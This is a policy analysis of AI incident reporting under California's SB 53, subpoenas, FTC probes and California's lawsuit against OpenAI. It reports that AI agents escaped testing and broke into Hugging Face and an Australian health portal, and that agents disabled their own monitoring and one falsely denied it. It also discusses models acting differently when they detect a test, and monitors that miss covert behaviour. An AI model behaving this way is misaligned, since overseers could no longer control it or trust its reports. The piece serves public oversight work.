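The delay was longer after a breach in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would have done little to help, because the breach apparently injured nobody. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to California officials, and the law doesn't list foreign governments among those they may share reports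 with.

By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. According to the company's criteria, quoted in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, it notified an organisation if OpenAI's models had bypassed the organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The public therefore learned of some cases about four months or more after they happened.

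These cases come from companies that chose to search their records and publish what they found, so we can't use them to estimate how often models break into outside systems. But they show that developers can identify such events from logs, and that a company can apply a rule based on unauthorised access without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined, according to Constantin, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's "confidential information". OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

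SB 53's duty to report incidents covers some unreleased models, since reports must mention any link to internal use. But it leaves a gap for models still in training. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the compute threshold, so a developer could argue that a model does not qualify until its training run ends. OpenAI's request would close that gap, which matters because the first signs of trouble in OpenAI's own case came during training.

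The new definition of a serious incident would probably make a bigger difference. It requires neither an injury nor $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face breach would clearly meet it. Because it uses the word "could", it also covers some failed attempts. But it is in one way narrower than the criteria OpenAI used for its own notices, because it requires a threat to confidential information as well as to security controls. If agents overloaded a hospital's website without reading any data, the notice criteria would cover the event, but OpenAI's proposed definition might not.

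The request also went beyond information, because a duty to monitor models regulates conduct. Someone would have to decide how good the monitoring must be. OpenAI's monitoring detected the July activity eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face. Even with that delay, OpenAI might have complied with a law that required monitoring without setting a standard.

OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security across the industry. It also said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which helps explain the suspicion that it wanted competitors to bear similar costs. Asking California for more regulation also helped OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer. The state's attorney general opened an investigation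 in September and later subpoenaed the company.

California had not changed the definition by November, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state still needed to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents. Newsom had meanwhile ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

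### Choosing what triggers a report

An official does not need to know how to evaluate models to record that one entered a hospital's network. Incident reporting should therefore work even while tests are immature, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended it to California in 2025. SB 53 loses part of this advantage because some of its reporting requirements depend on a judgment about catastrophic risk.

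To apply the deception clause, a developer has to judge how much an event changed the apparent likelihood of a catastrophe, and whether that change is material. Two incidents that OpenAI described in October show how hard this is. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A company that cannot explain its model's behaviour can report that the monitoring stopped working and that the agent gave a false answer, but it can't say with much confidence how far that behaviour raises the risk of a catastrophe.

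Legislators have several alternatives, which would have treated the Hugging Face breach differently.

| Trigger for a report | What the developer has to establish | Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Someone died or suffered an injury, or damage passed a set amount | No |
| Increased catastrophic risk | The event showed that a catastrophe was materially more likely | Arguable |
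| Near miss | The event could have caused serious harm in slightly different circumstances | Probably |
| Unauthorised access | A model entered another organisation's system without permission | Yes |

A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs is the easiest to defend in court, because hospitals and insurers can document injuries and losses. It also keeps the number of reports low. But it defeats the legislators' aim of learning about new capabilities early. Harm also depends on luck, since the same models might have broken into a water utility instead of a software-sharing platform.

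Near-miss reporting is designed to remove that element of luck. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions as well as crashes, since the causes are often the same. AI developers, however, have no equivalent of the minimum distances that air traffic controllers must keep between planes. Some OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, yet the people in charge of security in July did not recognise how much it mattered. A rule requiring near misses to be reported would have relied on those same people to recognise one.

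The phrase "loss of control" causes similar trouble even when no injury is required. When Bauer-Kahan raised it at the hearing, Lindsay answered that the term had technical and legal meanings and depended on factors such as whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. He would not classify the Hugging Face breach while the investigation continued. Guru emphasised that Claude had not broken out of its test environment, because the evaluator had left the connection open. Developers could argue about such distinctions for longer than 15 days, although none of them affects whether a model entered a stranger's computer system without permission.

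California already uses a factual trigger for data breaches, which KQED notes hacked companies must disclose. A business whose customer data is stolen may therefore have to disclose the theft, but SB 53 places no matching duty on a developer whose model carries out the attack.

Factual triggers also have drawbacks. Agents that browse the web may often break a site's rules in trivial ways, and a broad reporting requirement could produce hundreds of minor reports that make a serious one hard to spot. OpenAI's 100 notices suggest that a requirement limited to bypassed security and disrupted services would produce a manageable number of reports, at least for now. A rule about access would also miss some of the worst dangers, such as a model that helps a terrorist produce a virus without entering anyone's computer. Legislators would need a separate trigger for that, and another for the theft of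 weights whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Defining a reportable event is hard in older fields too. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report. The difficulty is deciding what is serious, and a state can postpone part of that decision by requiring a short notice whenever specified events occur and letting officials choose which notices to pursue. Officials would still have to assess risk with imperfect methods, but they would have the facts in front of them, and whether they heard about an event would no longer depend on the company's own estimate of its seriousness.

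The state would also have to decide which models the reporting requirement covers. One of Anthropic's first three cases involved a model that the company did not consider a frontier model, so reporting the case would have been voluntary no matter how much damage the model did. Guru suggested that legislators consider lowering the compute threshold. They could instead keep the threshold to identify developers, and require those developers to report break-ins by any of their models.

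## Confidential reports on models used inside the companies

OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so the company did not have to publish a transparency report on it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires that report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. A company could therefore do research with its strongest model for a year without publishing anything about that model. SB 53 covers internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, mainly through a separate report that only state officials see.

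### Models that stay inside

A rule that applies when a model is released protects people from what customers might do with it, but inside the company, much of the danger comes from the systems the model can access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models may have access to model weights and training systems. Unlike a chatbot on a customer's phone, a misaligned internal model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could use this access to skew safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the data that will train its successor.

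These dangers grow as models do more of the research. Anthropic said its staff became four times as productive on average with Claude Mythos Preview, which they used widely while the company was still developing it. If one model does much of the work of building the next, a hidden fault can pass to the new model before anyone outside the company has examined the old one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the full automation of AI research among the problems California has yet to address.

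Companies may also keep more of their best models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

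The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot measure the gap they described, but some of its effects are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The companies' replies to Mills did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

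If companies stop releasing their strongest models, the transparency reports will describe only weaker ones. The confidential reports would then become California's main regular source of information about the most capable AI systems.

### What Cal OES receives

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. This includes released models that the company uses for its own work. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. A developer could set a yearly schedule, and the statute gives Cal OES no explicit power to reject it. The attorney general could argue in court that a year is too long for systems that change every few weeks.

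An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this information public. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements to address opponents' concerns. In the law itself, they justified the secrecy by saying that publishing such information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

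Cal OES must protect the summaries from intruders and give access only to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist has no right to obtain one. Answers to the federal survey under the Defense Production Act are similarly confidential.

The statute's provisions on review, sharing and annual reporting cover incident reports but don't mention the internal-use summaries. Cal OES has no express duty to read the summaries and no express authority to warn anyone if it finds something alarming. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to send an adequate summary but has no explicit right under the statute to see what the developer sent.

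A company on the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by early December 2026. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal and quotes the duty to report, but does not give the number of summaries received or describe their contents.

Governor Newsom's public case for stricter rules doesn't cite anything the state learned from the confidential summaries. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed in September, cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement of proposals that include limits on self-improving AI, also relies on the hacks. Officials may have learned a great deal from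 the summaries, but the public has no way to find out.

### A summary of "any assessment"

The sentence that creates this duty does not require companies to make any assessment. Read literally, it lets a company that made none in a quarter send nothing. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the duty as reporting "a risk assessment" every three months, which is stricter than the statute's wording.

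SB 53's rules on frontier AI frameworks partly close the gap. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must follow it. If a developer committed in its framework to assessing every new model before its researchers use it, it would break the law by skipping an assessment and would have to send Cal OES a summary of each one it carried out.

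But the company decides what to promise in its framework. If the framework requires a new assessment only when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, and lets the company judge what "much more capable" means, several quarters could pass without an assessment.

A court might read the law more strictly. A default schedule of every three months would make little sense if developers were free never to assess internal use, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer that assesses nothing would be taking a real legal risk, which it could greatly reduce by doing a brief assessment and submitting a brief summary, since that satisfies the wording.

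SB 53 also doesn't specify what a summary must contain, though it lists four items for an incident report. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company may not describe an alarming assessment as reassuring. Proving a violation would require the original assessment, but the rule that companies must keep unredacted text for five years covers only published documents, not the assessments behind the confidential summaries.

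### What the reports could contain

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research proposed a list of questions that could fill this gap. They drew the questions from studies of internal deployment and from what companies already publish about released models. The questions fall into four categories, and answering each category carries different risks for a company.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
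|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; how far internal models surpass public ones; the share of internal computing that runs on them | Competitors learn the company's research strategy and may speed up their own automation |
| Usage | Which tasks the models perform; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews | Competitors learn the company's methods; the public or regulators object to weak oversight |
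| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors; results of tests for misalignment | Thieves or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access; how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour | Companies avoid examining themselves closely; competitors cite one another's weak practices to excuse their own |

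The right level of detail varies even within a category. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without helping an attacker, but describing the exact design of a monitoring system could show an attacker what it misses. For computing, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad or relative figures and giving precise ones only to regulators or other trusted parties.

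They expect companies to object to answering every question, so they single out four that they consider especially useful and not too burdensome. A developer would explain which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safeguards it uses. It would also report what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

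Companies can report most of this information without mature tests. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes to its training systems in three months and experts review 300 of them. The company can calculate the 15 percent review rate from its own records, and an inspector could check the figure against them. The percentage doesn't show whether the experts read carefully, which is why the question about method matters. Comparing the abilities of internal and public models is harder. Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks for AI research and software engineering, but concede that the best models may be nearing the top of the scale, where scores are less informative.

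Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Adding a section to the document that accompanies each released model would be easier, but it could miss work unconnected to that release, such as an agent that runs safety tests all year. A fixed timetable also means officials don't have to rely on the company to notice a significant change. The first report would probably take the most work, because a company would have to inventory its internal models.

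### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A confidential report can contain facts that would be dangerous to publish. If a company discovers that its agents can hide their actions from a particular monitoring system, officials need to know which system failed and how. A public report would have to omit those details until the company had fixed the flaw, when the warning would be less useful. Companies may also be more candid if competitors and customers cannot read their answers.

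Companies still have reasons to withhold information from confidential reports, so a cautious lawyer would edit a confidential summary almost as carefully as a public one. A company that tells Cal OES it skipped a promised safety check has admitted to breaking its own framework, and SB 53 gives it no immunity for doing so. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidential reporting can limit public embarrassment but cannot stop regulators from finding a company's practices inadequate.

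The larger drawback of confidentiality is that fewer people can find mistakes. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. He needed privileged access, so publishing a short summary would not have been enough, but his work shows that a skilled outsider can find weaknesses that a company has missed. Under SB 53, any outside scrutiny of the summaries depends on a few state employees. They include at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study of SB 53 and now works at Cal OES.

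Public reports would also let researchers compare companies and hold them to their earlier statements. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check its report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because their published frameworks create a written record. That view is too optimistic about the summaries, because an outsider who reads a framework's promise to assess internal models cannot tell without the summary whether the company did so or what it found.

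Collecting the summaries in one office also creates a security risk. If companies report candidly, Cal OES will hold descriptions of the safeguards at every large developer, including their known weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the office could learn how to target all of them at once. Shorter, vaguer summaries would reduce that risk but be less useful to the officials who read them.

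Charnock and colleagues propose splitting the information between a general report for the public and a detailed report sent through secure channels to regulators or independent evaluators. Companies could prepare the public version with little effort by redacting the summaries they already send to California. Some have voluntarily published similar information. OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misalignment before using it widely.

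The tasks that models perform, the uses a company forbids and the share of the models' work that humans review could mostly be public, while precise computing figures and the results of attacks on safeguards stay confidential. This division is better than SB 53's near-total secrecy. Someone competent outside the company would still need to read the confidential part. Newsom's September order asked for advice on one way to arrange this, by having independent organisations verify the risk assessments that companies must file.

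## Subpoenas and investigations after something has gone wrong

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives a summary that the developer wrote, but an official with a subpoena can demand the emails, logs and test results behind it. Lawyers call subpoenas and similar orders compulsory process. After the break-ins of summer 2026, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, sent several of these orders to AI companies. They did not need a law about AI to issue them.

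### What a subpoena can demand

Officials usually subpoena a company after someone has suffered harm or when they suspect wrongdoing. A reporting law requires every company above a threshold to write answers to the same questions, whereas a subpoena is addressed to one company and mainly covers documents that already exist. Employees wrote many of these documents without expecting an official to read them. Officials can also make executives and engineers testify under oath, and witnesses who lie can be prosecuted for perjury.

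Alabama published its demand to OpenAI, so outsiders can see how much an investigator may ask for. Attorney General Steve Marshall announced it on 24 August, in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The demand itself, the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Its 16 requests include:

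- the name of everyone involved in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach
- all documents about those tests and about how OpenAI discovered the breach
- the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and the documents about those concerns
- all documents about any other case in which an OpenAI model entered a computer, network or account without authorisation

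The last request sets no minimum level of harm and applies to every OpenAI model, regardless of training compute. It therefore covers the break-ins that don't meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI had to produce every version of each document, including drafts. If a document no longer existed, the company had to say who destroyed it, when and why. It could withhold material protected by legal privilege, such as advice from its lawyers, but had to list each item with its author and recipients. Whoever compiled the response had to sign an affidavit.

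A subpoena this broad often starts a negotiation. The company's lawyers object to some requests and try to narrow others, and if the two sides can't agree, officials may have to ask a court to enforce the demand. That can take months, so investigators try to secure the evidence early. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instructing the company to keep all materials "relating in any way" to the breach (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could control them. The letter was not a subpoena, but a company that deletes records after receiving such a letter risks being accused of destroying evidence.

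### The Federal Trade Commission's two tools

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC uses this power mostly to study industries. On 25 January 2024, a day before BIS sent out its AI survey, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about cloud computing companies' large investments in AI developers. It wanted to know how these deals affected competition.

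FTC staff published a report on the deals a year later. They described how the cloud companies had acquired equity and certain rights to the developers' revenue, while the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' computing services. The FTC is not allowed to publish trade secrets, but it still gave the public a general account of what it had learned, which BIS never did for its AI survey. The FTC's subject was easier to discuss publicly because the existence of the deals was already known and describing their terms would not help anyone steal a model.

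In September 2025 the FTC used section 6(b) to study companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking among other things how they tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC could ask this without first deciding how to measure that harm.

When the FTC suspects a company has broken consumer protection law, it can send a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. The demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony, which the FTC can use in a lawsuit. OpenAI received one in July 2023 about its data security and false statements ChatGPT had generated about people. The demand became public because the Washington Post obtained a copy.

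The FTC's current investigation of AI developers began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the agency sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Curi (2026) reports that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies.

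The FTC is interested in marketing because the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Investigators can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its engineers were reporting to one another at the time, without needing an agreed measure of how dangerous the model was.

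Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The direct victims of the known break-ins were mostly companies and public bodies. If the FTC relied on the danger of future incidents instead, it would have to estimate their likelihood and harm, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

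On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson said, without giving details, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its planned stock market listing to investors that day. It told them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

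### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already spent about a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to change its corporate structure, partly to protect the charitable assets of what began as a non-profit. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says he obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

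In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC 47 days later, on 16 November.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He alleges that the company promised secure test environments and constant oversight, but removed its models' safeguards during experiments and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations.

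The case rests on two California statutes, neither written for AI. One, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can judge OpenAI against its own promises. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is voluntary, but a company can still mislead people by describing practices it doesn't follow.

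The other statute lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. To win, he must persuade a court that this interference is substantial and unreasonable. The past break-ins give him concrete evidence, but the court may also have to judge how much danger remains.

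Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. They could be far higher if the court instead counted every misleading message to a customer as a violation.

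The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge who told OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests would be imposing a conduct duty, which SB 53 mostly avoids.

### What came from OpenAI's answers

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta doesn't specify in the complaint's introduction whether OpenAI made the admission in a document, a written answer or a conversation.

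The 50 or so undisclosed incidents may have been minor, or may have affected only OpenAI's own computers, so this doesn't prove that the company hid its worst cases. Bonta knows the number of incidents but says that OpenAI refused to provide "detailed information about the full universe of incidents". According to him, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms.

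Much of the rest was public before Bonta sued. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers had described the July attack in detail. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal, apparently the foreign health database mentioned in the complaint, had been public since September. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also used two of OpenAI's own publications. In one, the company disclosed that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and in the other it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint's account of what happened therefore draws more on voluntary disclosure than on compelled documents.

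Internal records could still settle some disputed points. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its published timeline, OpenAI gives some credit to its own security monitoring. The original alerts and messages, and sworn testimony from the engineers on duty, could establish who noticed what and when. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get this evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and testimony from the other under a judge's supervision.

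OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other labs has some support. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluation organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But OpenAI could still have misled people about its own safeguards, even if every developer's were equally weak.

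### Investigations compared with routine reports

| | Routine report | Section 6(b) study | Subpoena or civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Every developer the law covers | Companies the FTC selects | A named company or person |
| When | On a schedule or after a defined event | When the FTC decides to study a subject | Usually after harm or suspicion |
| What officials receive | A document written for them | Mainly written answers, sometimes with documents | Existing records, written answers and sworn testimony |
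| What the public sees | Whatever the reporting law makes public | Sometimes a staff report without trade secrets | Often nothing unless officials sue or settle |

Investigators with compulsory powers can obtain information that a company's report leaves out. A company might truthfully tell Cal OES that its tests found little risk, without mentioning that two engineers had called the tests too short to be useful. A request like Alabama's for employees' safety concerns would cover the engineers' messages and the company's original risk assessment, of which SB 53 requires only a summary.

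But investigations take time. Bonta sued more than four months after the agents entered Hugging Face, and said he still had not received most of what he had asked for. A warning within SB 53's 15-day deadline can help other developers check their systems, even if it contains far less than a subpoena would eventually uncover.

Investigations may also make companies more careful about what they write down, since each new subpoena gives them another reason to follow lawyers' usual advice against recording dangers. Companies that suffer data breaches often have outside lawyers commission the technical investigation, partly in the hope that privilege will protect the findings, and AI developers could do the same after safety incidents. An order to preserve records prevents a company from deleting them, but it can't recover a warning that an engineer gave only in conversation.

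Employees also have reasons to be cautious about talking to investigators and other outsiders. Alabama's demand for the names of everyone who raised a safety concern may lead investigators to useful witnesses, but the company's lawyers also learn who those witnesses are. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees whom it accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the three had violated its procedures for handling sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, colleagues may now hesitate to talk to outsiders, which makes formal whistleblower protection more important.

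The public may never learn what investigators found. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but did not comment further on the investigation. A group of states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over possible harm to users. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about that investigation, and none had replied by the time Fortune (2026) published the story. Officials have good reasons for this silence, since it protects trade secrets, witnesses and companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. But if they close a case without suing or settling, other developers and regulators may learn nothing from it.

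Officials also choose whom to investigate, and that choice can be political. Anthropic warned investors that it expected to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Curi describes as part of the administration's effort to look tough on AI companies. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents, so this doesn't show that the FTC chose its targets unfairly. But a reporting law that applies to every large developer gives officials less discretion to favour or punish particular ones.

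Investigators also need a reason to start. Alabama based its requests on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's published accounts and a Reuters story, and several of the requests quote them. Companies that disclose incidents therefore attract subpoenas that they may have avoided by keeping quiet. Mandatory reports could reduce that disadvantage by giving investigators leads on every developer, but only if investigators can read them. SB 53 gives the attorney general no explicit right to the confidential summaries, so Bonta might have to subpoena OpenAI to learn what it had told the state about its internal models.

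## Whether the reports are only as good as the developers' own tests

Even a subpoena that uncovers every test a company ran can't produce the result of a test nobody ran, and reporting laws have the same limit. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests, and Biden's executive order initially asked for the results of whatever tests developers had already run on certain dangers. An obvious objection to both is that the government's information can be only as good as the developers' own testing.

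A reported test result depends on three decisions by the developer: which dangers to test for, how hard to try to bring out the ability or behaviour, and how to interpret the outcome. A developer that makes these decisions badly will mislead its readers even if it reports honestly. But this objection defeats the case for mandatory reporting as a whole only if the reports contain little else of value and readers learn nothing from a poor account of a test.

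### How a staff survey supported a finding of "very low" risk

In February 2026 Anthropic issued its first Risk Report, which explained how dangerous the company considers its models. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Its evidence included an internal survey about the use of the models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found problems at almost every stage between the survey questions and the conclusion.

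| Stage | What Anthropic did | What readers could no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Offered too few answer options, in a framing that METR wanted changed | Finer differences in how much the model could do |
| Choosing respondents | Asked a small sample | What other staff had experienced |
| Collecting answers | Relied on people's impressions, although METR's earlier research had shown how poorly calibrated such answers can be | How well the impressions matched the facts |
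| Counting | Treated one missing answer as a negative one | That someone had not answered |
| Building the argument | Considered the full automation of research, but not a large acceleration before that point | Whether danger could arrive earlier |
| Stating the conclusion | Called the risk "very low" | How much doubt the earlier stages had introduced |

The miscounted answer is the most embarrassing of these problems, but the small sample probably matters more. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and all ten answer no. If 26 percent of the whole staff would have answered yes, a sample of ten would contain only noes about 5 percent of the time, so ten noes don't rule out that a quarter of the staff disagrees.

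METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied solely on the company's report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the text. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still held that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

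An official who read only Anthropic's document would have found a correct conclusion without a good reason to believe it. The summaries that developers send to Cal OES could leave out even more detail. One could easily state the rating and mention a staff survey without giving the number of respondents.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for instance by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. *Project Naptime* (2024) describes how Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, retested models on hacking tasks that Meta had published. Better tools and repeated attempts raised the top score on one group of tasks from 0.05 to 1.00. A developer that had reported the first score would have described its own test accurately but badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do.

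The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

One developer could report that a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, while another could report that the same model solved it within 50 attempts, and both would be right. The result over 50 attempts is more relevant to hacking, because attackers can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and need only one success. If a failed attempt is costly or exposes the attacker, the 5 percent figure is more relevant. SB 53 doesn't require developers to state how many attempts or which tools they gave the model, so readers may not know which kind of figure they have.

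A test can also be too easy to show that a model lacks a more advanced ability. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated, meaning that a model gets nearly everything right. Anthropic kept its rating for the danger from automated research at "low" but expressed less confidence in it. Without harder tests, a company has to rely more on surveys and its staff's judgment.

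### Models that recognise a test

Even a thorough test can give misleading results if a model behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, including researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A safety report could truthfully give the 0.4 percent figure even though the rate in ordinary use might be higher.

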